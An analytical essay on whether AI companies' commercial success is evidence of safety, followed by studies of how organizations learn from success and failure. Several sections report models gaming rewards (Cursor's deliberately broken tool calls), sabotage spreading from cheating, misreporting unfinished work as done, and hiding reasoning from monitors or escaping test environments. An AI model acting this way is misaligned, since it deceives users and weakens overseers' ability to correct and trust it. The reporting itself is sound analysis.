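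The best case for training on real users comes from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe turning customers' reactions into training rewards and releasing a new version of their coding model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in customers' code, which is better evidence of quality than a click made a few seconds after reading a response.

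Even so, the model learned two ways to cheat. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately making a broken call when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer questions, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, and changed the reward.

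Developers call such behavior reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain in a live product than in a simulation, because customers trying to finish their work object to it. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Both points are sound for faults that interfere with customers' work, but they do not help with a security hole that nobody finds, because the customer keeps the edit and the model is rewarded for it.

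These products support the simulations' finding that models learn whatever raises the signal, including tricks their developers did not expect, but they do not confirm the experiments' rates of lying and manipulation. Commercial developers usually combine several rewards and run other checks before release, whereas Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to expose a weakness. But if a company published only its rates of hearts, clicks and surviving edits, readers could not tell whether its product had falsely confirmed a booking.

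### When the customer sees only the finished work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and changing settings. The customer often sees only the result and the agent's summary. If people judge the work by its result, training can reward a shortcut as highly as honest work.

Models become more likely to cheat as honest progress gets harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked both real performance and the training score, and found that cheating began when real performance stopped improving or started to fall. A developer watching only the score could mistake the cheating for continued progress. The models also cheated on a harder set of programming problems, though less often, apparently because cheating successfully was harder there too.

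A study Anthropic published in November 2025 found that the effects of learning to cheat can spread beyond the original task. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments from the company's own training where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

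The researchers then gave the model standard safety training based on chat-style requests. Afterward it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. This matters for commercial signals because a user rating usually follows a conversation. Such a model could earn excellent ratings that accurately reflect its behavior in chat, but the company would be wrong to assume that it behaves as well when it works alone. The researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chosen environments that allowed it, so the study shows that this difference can occur, but not how common it is in products.

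Two later papers tested ways to prevent such problems. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave an open model from OpenAI character training, which is meant to instill stable values, and then trained it on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model still learned to cheat on new tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents before the coding training. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned, in the hope that the model could then cheat on a test without becoming worse in other ways, but they did not protect it. A good character established early in training may therefore not survive later rewards for cheating.

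### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, thinks a milder version of this problem is already common. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, he argues that models often pursue apparent success by making their work look good, leaving out problems and claiming to have finished when they haven't. He based this mainly on long, difficult tasks he had given to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

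In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the model described keeping the old functions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

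Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script reported errors, but the model told the user the job was done. He discovered the errors when he tried to use the machines. On some kinds of very hard tasks with no automatic check, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Asking a second model to review the work often helped, but the first model's confident write-up sometimes misled the second.

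Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model can score well for work that only looks complete. He describes habits that scored well in training, helped along by something like motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models are pursuing a hidden plan.

There are good reasons not to generalize from this to all AI models, and he raises several himself. He pushes models to the limit of their abilities and often leaves them to work unsupervised, so ordinary customers probably see these problems much less often. It can be hard to tell whether a model hid a fault or failed to understand it. The models also tended to admit what they had left undone when he asked, which a model determined to deceive him would be unlikely to do. His evidence is one expert's experience, with no comparison group and few counts of how often the problems occurred.

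Greenblatt also notes that Anthropic's reports had described these models as very well aligned. He and Anthropic could both be right about the tasks they looked at. Anthropic has since released newer models and reports that they are better aligned, but Greenblatt warned that a fixed set of tests can make progress look greater than it is. Cheating is most common near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves with each release.

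The strongest commercial objection is that customers want finished work, so companies have good reason to fix the problem. Greenblatt largely agrees where the failures are easy to notice. Considering tasks as hard for future models as his were for models in April, he gave about a 70 percent chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought similar behavior was very likely to persist on work that is extremely hard to check, such as research on which experts disagree.

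If he is right, complaints could fall much faster than faults. Suppose a coding agent delivers 100 flawed pieces of work a month and customers notice 60 of them. The company uses their complaints to eliminate 50 of those faults. Complaints fall by 83 percent, from 60 to 10, but flawed pieces of work fall by only half, from 100 to 50, and customers now notice only a fifth of those that remain. The product has improved, but by less than the drop in complaints suggests.

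Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to a Forbes Australia report on the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. His reason is that training rewards high scores and models are learning to game the grading.

In September 2026, a review by Anthropic found misaligned conduct by its own models during cybersecurity tests. Sales and ratings could hardly have revealed it, because the tests involved no customers. Paying customers might not have revealed it either. If an agent broke into a third party's system while looking for weaknesses in a customer's network, the company would have to find out from the third party or from its own records of what the agent did.

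## Do AI companies treat commercial success as evidence of safety?

AI companies and their supporters connect business with safety in several ways, and it is easy to run these claims together:

- Releasing products teaches a company about risks it would not have found in the laboratory.
- Customers reward safer products, so a company can make money by making its models safe.
- A company's success so far shows that its method of alignment works.

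All three could be true of the same company, but each needs its own evidence. A company might learn a lot from its users and win customers by fixing what they complain about, and still not know how its models behave in situations nobody checks.

### Learning from release

In early 2025, OpenAI made the case for learning from the release of AI systems in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company says it used to expect a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person. If that were right, companies could learn little about the powerful system from weaker ones, and could only practice for it by treating each system with far more caution than its abilities seemed to need. OpenAI says this is how it treated GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse.

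The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Releasing models also gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit sooner. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

Sales matter to this argument only because more users try more things, which gives the company more information about safety. A company could learn more from a product that sold badly because it kept failing in new ways than from a popular one.

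The argument works best when each model is much like the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment suits frequent releases with minor changes, and that he was not convinced OpenAI's systems would differ so little. Anthropic's releases are frequent, but the changes are not minor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the company releases a model every three to four months and that each is a significant step up.

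The company must also be able to recover from the problems it discovers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful behavior before a company has dealt with it. OpenAI partly addresses this concern in its document. It says it assesses models both before and after release, and that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. It might give those models only to trusted users, or keep them in-house and release only their outputs.

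In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, provided the company takes proper precautions. He writes that the case for it is primarily a business one, for OpenAI as for everyone else, and that it is "essentially a coincidence" that the safety case currently supports it too. If the safety case later turns against releasing a model, the commercial reasons to release it will remain. He therefore thinks iterative deployment is a good policy only if a company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

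Mowshowitz also mentions effects of a release that user feedback would not reveal. ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI, brought OpenAI more capital and helped turn it into a product company. A release can therefore speed up the development of more dangerous models even if the released model behaves perfectly.

### How much evidence should stop a release?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and took part in the discussions about GPT-2, objected to the company's account of that model's release. He said OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one. He also said that none of this caution depended on expecting a sudden jump.

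Brundage was more concerned about the burden of proof. He thought the document treated worries as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that its approach was "otherwise, just keep shipping." He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that delaying a release would cost $100 million and would prevent an accident that would cost $10 billion. If p is the probability of the accident without the delay, the company should delay when

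p × $10 billion > $100 million

or when p is above 1 percent. A company that delayed only when it was 90 percent sure of an accident would go ahead at a risk of 50 percent, accepting an expected loss of $5 billion to save $100 million. The same calculation favors release when the risk is below 1 percent, so it does not support holding back every model that worries someone. Real companies can't estimate p this precisely, which makes it important who has to produce the evidence.

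GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz argued that the concerns about it look silly only in hindsight, because OpenAI did not know what would happen and the staged release let it find out while it could still withdraw the model. If a company concludes from this that it was too careful, it is judging its caution by a single good result.

He also warned that when AI is improving exponentially, a company that waits to see harm will respond too late. Suppose the damage a model could do doubles with each release and a safeguard takes three releases to develop. If the company starts work when the potential damage first becomes serious, the potential damage will be eight times as great by the time the safeguard is ready. OpenAI's document also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. The disagreement is over whether a company that expects steady progress will act that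 early.

### The case that safety sells

Anthropic's leaders have made the best-known case that customers reward safety. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it focused too much on commercial products. Amodei told Kahn that Anthropic later found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses wanted, because businesses value trust and reliability.

Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's operations in the Americas, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. They ask whether it follows instructions and how often it makes things up. Many also feel that Claude is harder to get to reveal company secrets or produce hate speech. An executive at the software company Salesforce said customers in finance and health care had pushed his firm toward Anthropic because they considered its model more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks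 support these customers' views.

The market is good at correcting faults that occur often, that buyers notice and can trace to the product, and that harm the buyers themselves. Suppose a business uses AI to read 1,000 invoices a day and its staff check the results. One supplier's model misreads 2 percent of them and another's 1 percent. After a week, the staff will have found about 140 errors from the first model and 70 from the second, a difference far too large to be chance. The first supplier will have to improve its model or lose the customer.

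Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI for safety, saw faults of this kind in an experiment where Claude ran the vending machines at Anthropic's office. The model offered a 25 percent discount to all Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, and told people to pay through an account that did not exist. A shopkeeper who lost money this way would soon notice and stop using the product.

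In September 2026, Anthropic updated two of its newest models, Fable and Mythos, to address criticism of their cost, data-sharing terms and tendency to refuse requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Fixing faults that customers notice can make a model better aligned, but market feedback is a poor guide to rare faults. Suppose a model that reads invoices took some disastrous action once in every ten million invoices. A business processing 1,000 invoices a day would wait about 27 years, on average, to see it happen once. Customer complaints about refusals also don't show how many of those refusals protected someone else.

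### What else customers reward

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's success comes from safety. Kahn reports that Claude has won business customers largely because it does their work better, especially coding. Figma, a design software company, chose it for one product because of the code it wrote. Microsoft switched to it for some office features because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

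A reputation for safety may also attract customers. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has said that Anthropic's safety-first positioning assured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors'. Some of those buyers may have run their own tests, but orders from buyers who relied on the company's description of itself are not independent evidence that the description is true.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" in its marketing. She thinks the company focused on possible future catastrophes and paid too little attention to the harm chatbots can already do. Her criticism complicates the claim that customers reward safety, because customers, companies and critics may each mean something different by the word.

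Some customers penalize companies for safety restrictions. In early 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presents this as a problem with competition because when one company refuses on safety grounds, a rival is likely to step in. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for military use.

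Sales growth and measured alignment can also move in different directions. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) called this poor growth by the company's standards and wrote that people had disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Yet Opus 5 had been Anthropic's most aligned model to date on the company's automated audit. Managers who judged alignment by growth might have concluded that their alignment methods were getting worse. This is only one quarter, and Mowshowitz gives other possible reasons for the slowdown, including a strong new model from OpenAI, Fable's data-retention rules and the time of year.

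In February 2026, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that it made things harder for itself with its safety work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*).

This is compatible with what he told Kahn two months earlier. Work that makes Claude more reliable or protects a customer's secrets can pay for itself, but a company needs some other reason to spend money and time on dangers that no customer will notice.

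### Does anyone say that success proves the method?

In its document, OpenAI does not treat success as proof of alignment, and in places it argues against doing so. The company says it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default" from current training, and that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also says that safety is often harder to measure, and therefore to optimize, than an ability such as solving math problems.

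The Anthropic executives Kahn interviewed don't make the claim either. They come closest when they stress that Claude's reliability is essentially inseparable from the company's emphasis on safety. But a model can reliably finish a customer's task by doing something it should not, as Opus 5 occasionally did when it tried to get around network restrictions. Customers who pay for reliability therefore don't always test safety as well.

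In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic justified their decisions about powerful models by pointing to risks and safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if people followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Either company could have misjudged its safeguards, but other people can at least test safeguards directly.

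Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company states that it must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

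Critics found these warnings inadequate. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus covered existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary business matters and played down the danger. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that it contained little about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus is weak evidence of what managers believe, because companies have legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong.

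People at these companies could still act as if success proved the method without saying so. Levitt and March counted shared beliefs among an organization's routines, and nobody has to write those beliefs down. The burden of proof that worried Brundage could have the same effect. If a company releases each model unless someone proves it dangerous, each launch without an incident makes the next objection harder to sustain, as Barkett and colleagues argued, even though an incident was unlikely anyway.

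### Aligning a product and aligning a superintelligence

A company could also draw too much comfort from real progress. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, an online essay, argues that people who work on AI safety are gaining a false sense of security by confusing two problems that are now both called alignment. Product alignment means that an AI does roughly what people ask, as far as anyone can observe. Superintelligence alignment means knowing how to build a mind far more capable than any human and still have things go well.

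The paper gives commercial and practical reasons why companies concentrate on products. Product alignment makes AI more useful immediately, so it earns money. It also suits the machine-learning skills companies already have, and outside funders find it easier to judge. Researchers can test their theories by experiment, whereas with a superintelligence they might not survive to learn that a theory was wrong.

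Researchers also usually assume that what they study is not trying to fool them. A highly capable model might detect that it was being tested, fake the data, or produce results designed to persuade the researchers. Good behavior from a weaker model would then be poor evidence about its successor, because the successor could have the ability and a reason to imitate that behavior.

The danger increases if AI models build their own successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The essay compares each new generation to a roll of the dice. Suppose each has a 98 percent chance of keeping the safety properties of the one before. After 35 generations, the chance that all of them have done so is

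0.98³⁵ = 0.49

or slightly less than even. The calculation assumes that the odds stay the same and that nobody repairs a failure.

One reader of the essay challenged this picture, asking what evidence there was that current methods would fail on more capable models. The reader suggested that a model trained on good principles might pass them on, and that each generation might hold them more deeply than the last. In that case the 98 percent would rise over time, and the long-run chance of success could be much higher. Another reader replied that nobody had shown current methods would succeed, and that companies should have to prove their systems safe. Like Brundage and OpenAI, the two readers disagreed partly about the burden of proof.

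Other readers questioned how sharp the distinction is. One pointed out that Anthropic is trying to make Claude refuse or redirect people when appropriate, which goes beyond obedience. Another said that a model's restraint need not be the only protection, since society could watch for dangerous AI projects much as it watches for nuclear weapons. The essay does say that product alignment can help and that well-behaved models might assist with the harder problem.

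OpenAI hopes to manage the change by using several defenses, so that a failure has to get past all of them. Mowshowitz supports this but doubts that the defenses would fail independently. Suppose training has failed and a company has four other defenses that each miss a dangerous action 10 percent of the time. All four would miss it once in 10,000 times if they fail independently, but once in ten if the skill that defeats one defeats them all. The company might not learn which figure applies from years of success against weaker models, because those models lacked the skill.

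Neither side can settle the question with current evidence, because no one has aligned a superintelligence or tried and failed. But a company can greatly improve its products without answering it.

### What insiders say

Many people inside AI companies recognize that selling a model is different from knowing it is safe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said these models were far stronger than any public one and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

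Their reasons concerned the models themselves, not customers. The sources said that training models with rewards had made them better at gaming those rewards, and that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

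The concern had been growing since the summer, when models from several companies broke out of test environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who says that OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, another AI company, led to a broader change in how the laboratories thought about building larger models safely. In September, a researcher named Marks resigned from Anthropic and said that employees in more senior positions were more worried, according to Fortune (2026). He said companies had no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that could nudge them toward better behavior.

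These accounts are strong evidence that some people in the industry have not mistaken popularity for safety, but weaker evidence of how common their doubts are. Mills's sources are anonymous, the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The accounts also don't show that the doubters make the decisions. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

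The staff who spoke to her feared that executives would choose profits over safety. That is a different failure from mistaking commercial success for evidence of safety, because an executive can understand the danger and release the model anyway. Marks likewise said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei has similarly said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, it would lose and stop existing as a company. Better evidence about safety would not remove this pressure, although it might make a bad decision harder to defend.

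Both companies told Mills they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products made with them. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The proposal would also weaken the argument that companies learn from releasing their models, because customers might report that a new drug or program worked well but would never have used the model that designed it.

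## Does research on firms confirm that success teaches badly?

Levitt and March drew mainly on case studies and theory to argue that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. Researchers have since tested parts of the argument on banks, airlines, trucking companies, launch organizations and surgeons. People learned the wrong lessons from success in some of these settings and useful ones in others. Some of the best-known results are weaker than they first appear.

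### Why disasters alone prove little

The most vivid examples of misleading success come from accidents. Investigators of an explosion or a crash often find that managers had grown confident because nothing had gone wrong before. Barkett and colleagues drew on three such disasters to argue that AI laboratories are drifting toward lower standards.

A collection of disasters can't show that overconfidence caused them, because it leaves out the overconfident organizations that had no disaster. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 organizations in an industry have overconfident managers, and 2 percent of organizations have a disaster whether their managers are overconfident or not. A researcher who studies only the 20 disasters will find overconfident managers in 18 of them and might conclude that overconfidence is a major cause. To discover that the rates are the same, the researcher would also have to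 look at organizations that had no disaster.

Jerker Denrell described a similar problem in 2003. Failed firms tend to drop out of view, so managers and researchers learn mostly from the survivors. Suppose 100 firms adopt a cautious method and each earns $10 million. Another 100 adopt a risky method, and half of them earn $20 million while the rest earn nothing and close. The two methods earn the same on average, but a survey of the surviving firms would show the risky ones earning twice as much. An AI company that copied the testing habits of its most successful rivals could make this mistake.

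A fair test needs a sample of firms chosen without regard to their outcomes. Several of the studies below come close, although firms that failed drop out of some of their samples.

### Banks that thought their mergers had gone well

The most direct test comes from *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005), which studied mergers between American banks, partly because it is hard to tell whether a merger has worked. An absorbed bank no longer has its own accounts to examine. Zollo argued that managers who can't measure their results may judge their skill by how many mergers they have completed, so their confidence can grow faster than their competence. He called this a confidence trap.

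In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies. Of the 164 that were eligible, 51 replied, and 29 of those had made enough acquisitions for the analysis. These 29 banks had completed 167 acquisitions between 1986 and 1995. A knowledgeable manager at each bank rated its acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great." Zollo compared these ratings with each bank's stock returns over the three years after each deal, relative to companies of similar size and valuation.

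The ratings and the returns were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.063, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

Banks that considered more of their past deals successful also did worse after the next one. A bank one standard deviation above average in the share of past deals it considered successful had a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower, other things being equal. This alone is weak evidence, because an unusually good run tends to be followed by more ordinary results whatever managers believe. Zollo therefore checked whether the pattern changed with experience. The same difference went with returns 14 points lower at a bank with an average number of past deals, and 32 points lower at a bank with one standard deviation more experience. If managers had been learning to judge their deals better, the gap should have narrowed with experience.

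The low correlation may be partly due to noise in the returns rather than managers' mistakes, because a bank's stock price reflects far more than one acquisition. Some banks made several acquisitions within three years, so the same months of returns count toward more than one deal, and the 167 cases contain less information than 167 independent ones would. Managers also gave their ratings in 1996, up to ten years after the deals, so the ratings may not match what they believed when they decided on the next deal. Zollo (2009) reported the same main findings from this research in *Superstitious learning in strategic events*.

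Other evidence suggests that the harm from experience may be temporary. Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999), in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, examined 449 acquisitions and found that results got worse as companies gained some experience, then improved as they gained more. Companies also did better when a new target resembled their earlier ones. According to Zollo, their explanation is that companies first apply old lessons to deals that only look similar, and later learn to tell the difference.

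### Companies whose industries changed

A company can also be right about why it succeeded and still go wrong when conditions change. In *The Paradox of Success*, Audia, Locke and Smith (2000) studied 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies for about five years before and after the US government stopped controlling prices and entry in their industries. This change came in 1978 for airlines and 1980 for trucking.

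They measured a company's past success by comparing its profit margin with the middle of its industry. They measured how far it stuck with its old strategy by how little seven financial and operating ratios, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking company's average load, varied after deregulation. The table shows how many standard deviations more or less companies stuck with their old strategy when their past success was one standard deviation higher.

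| Industry | Past success → sticking with the old strategy | Sticking with the old strategy → change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 0.83 | −0.82 |
| Trucking | 0.24 | −0.13 |

The airline figures are striking but come from only 25 companies. In trucking, sticking with the old strategy explained 2 percent of the differences in how performance changed, and the result was borderline statistically significant.

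Even that small effect may not be real. The most successful trucking companies had the most room to decline, and they also changed their strategies least. Past success had a correlation of 0.25 with keeping the old strategy and −0.44 with the later change in performance. Multiplying the two gives −0.11, nearly all of the −0.12 correlation between keeping the old strategy and the change in performance. The companies that kept their strategies may therefore have declined mainly because they started from a high point.

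Denrell's problem affects this study too, because the airline sample included only carriers that operated throughout the ten years. The study understates the harm if the most stubborn airlines went bankrupt, and overstates the harm if the bankrupt ones had changed their strategies recklessly.

Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment, which avoids some of these difficulties. They had 168 business students each run a simulated mobile phone company for 13 rounds. For the first eight rounds, companies could grow by entering new markets and spending heavily on sales staff and advertising. Then the simulated government opened the market to more competition, growth slowed, and price cuts and alliances began to work better. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups and gave two of the groups detailed tips at the start, which made those students more successful.

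After the change, students in the more successful groups were more likely to keep using the old strategy (0.40 on the scale used in the table), and those who kept using it lost more profit (−0.74). Students could pay for advice from executives who had supported the company's ideas or from executives who had questioned them. The more successful students bought about as much information overall as the others, but less of it from the critics. They were also more confident in their strategy and set themselves higher goals.

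However, the groups differed in the advice they received as well as in their success, so some students may have kept the old strategy because someone had told them it was good, regardless of their results.

Earlier work on ordinary organizations supports the first half of the argument. Audia and colleagues cite research on 450 California hospitals and on 67 semiconductor manufacturers, which found that organizations that performed well changed their strategies less often. But a hospital that performs well may have no reason to change. Success leads companies to keep doing what they were doing, which is a mistake only when something important has changed.

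### Whether failure teaches better

Organizations might learn more from failure than from success. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared the two among organizations that launch satellites and other spacecraft into orbit. Failed launches are hard to hide and numerous enough to study. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* counts 4,517 successes and 419 failures, or about one failure in twelve launches.

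Madsen and Desai found that the chance of a successful launch rose with the number of earlier failures, and that organizations learned more effectively from failures than from successes. The organizations also lost what they had learned from success more quickly, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

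Failures could teach more than successes because people investigate them, whereas few organizations would examine a success as thoroughly. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, a commission reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

But the usual statistical method in this field can show learning where there is none. Researchers commonly use separate running totals of earlier successes and failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list the launch study among those that do this. When they applied the method to simulated data in which failures were random and no learning was possible, it still showed strong signs of learning from failure.

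To see why, consider an organization's launches after its first failure, up to and including its second. All but the last succeed, so the failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that stretch. The same happens in every later stretch that ends in a failure. In the calculation, successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. Since the overall failure rate isn't rising, earlier failures must then appear to make it less likely. A second flaw makes such results look statistically significant far more often than they should.

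Bennett and Snyder tested the usual method of measuring learning from failure on records of liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day of surgery as a failure. The method suggested that transplant centers learned from these deaths. But when the researchers assigned the deaths at random, so that they could teach the centers nothing, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

They then applied a corrected method, which uses only the most recent operations, to 111,719 transplants and found no direct evidence of learning. After one patient died within a day, the next patient's chance of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher than the normal rate of about 1 percent. This method could miss slower learning, such as a change in procedure that takes months to introduce.

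Bennett and Snyder don't claim to have refuted the launch study, since differences in its methods may reduce the problem, but the study's main result is now uncertain. Strategy Science (2026), which published their critique, gave the paper its annual award, and the award committee wrote that research on companies' experience with mergers could also be affected. The first flaw arises when the running totals count the same outcome that researchers are trying to predict. Zollo's study is less exposed to it because he used managers' ratings to predict stock returns.

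### Surgeons who learned from success

A study of surgeons provides the clearest evidence against the idea that success teaches badly. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years as they learned to perform bypass surgery without stopping the heart. The study covered 6,516 operations, and an operation counted as a failure if the patient died in the hospital.

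After adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between surgeons and hospitals, KC and colleagues found that each patient who survived a surgeon's operation lowered the next patient's odds of dying by about 0.7 percent, while each death raised those odds by about 19 percent. Surgeons still improved with practice because far more patients survived than died. For example, 100 operations with three deaths would lower the next patient's odds of dying by about 18 percent.

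Surgeons did seem to learn from other people's failures. Each death among the patients of colleagues at the same hospital lowered the odds of death among a surgeon's own patients by about 3.5 percent, though the result was only borderline statistically significant. Colleagues' successes made no clear difference. KC and coauthors attribute this pattern to how people assign blame. A surgeon whose patient dies may blame bad luck or a difficult case and change nothing, but may blame a colleague's loss on something the colleague did and take care to avoid it. The researchers had no direct evidence of what the surgeons thought.

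Another possible explanation is that some surgeons began to receive patients who were sicker in ways the records didn't show. Those surgeons would have more deaths and then keep having more, without having learned anything wrong. KC and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also used the two running totals that Bennett and Snyder criticized. That flaw makes failures look helpful and successes look harmful, so it is unlikely to have produced the opposite result.

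In response to questions about data in other papers by Gino, some of her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, which collects information on where the data in her papers came from. It would be useful for another team to repeat the surgeon study, which covers every operation of this kind in one state over ten years.

If the result holds, it is probably because success in surgery is good evidence of what surgeons want to know. They find out within days or weeks whether the patient survived, and keeping the patient alive is a large part of their goal. A bank manager who approves of a merger has much less evidence for that judgment.

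### Near misses and lucky managers

KC and colleagues could not tell which of the successful operations had nearly gone wrong. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but did not, partly by luck. It is a warning, but a company that records only final results will count it as a success.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had participants read about a manager who had made risky choices on a space mission. The ending varied between participants. Those who read that the mission escaped disaster only by luck judged the manager nearly as favorably as those who read that it succeeded outright.

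The manager made the same choices each time, so this is good evidence that people think better of a bad decision when it turns out well by luck. It is weaker evidence about what companies do, because judging a manager in a story is easier and has lower stakes than running the next mission. A real organization may also have engineers who investigate the fault even after a successful mission.

A near miss can be very informative to someone who records it. Suppose a valve sticks on five of a rocket's first ten flights, and a stuck valve destroys the rocket one time in ten. The chance that all ten flights end safely is

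0.9⁵ = 0.59

or 59 percent. Someone who counts only lost rockets will probably see a perfect record. Someone who counts stuck valves, and knows how dangerous they are, can estimate that the next flight has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster.

### When profit goes with safety

Commercial success can also accompany better safety. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the more profitable ones had fewer accidents. The relationship was stronger among the smaller airlines.

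A profitable airline can more easily pay for maintenance, training and newer aircraft, while one that is short of money may be tempted to put them off. Similarly, an AI company with strong revenue can afford more alignment research and can survive a delayed release, so its success may help make its models safer.

But profit would still be a poor guide to whether a particular safety method works. If profitable airlines are safer because they spend more on safety, they will lose that advantage once managers take profit as proof that they can spend less.

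Profit and safety can also conflict. *Safe or Profitable?* (2019), by Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve, examines how airlines weigh the two goals. Airlines get separate feedback on each, so a manager can see that a profitable year was also a bad year for safety. AI companies have no measure of alignment as reliable as a count of plane crashes.

### From airlines and banks to AI companies

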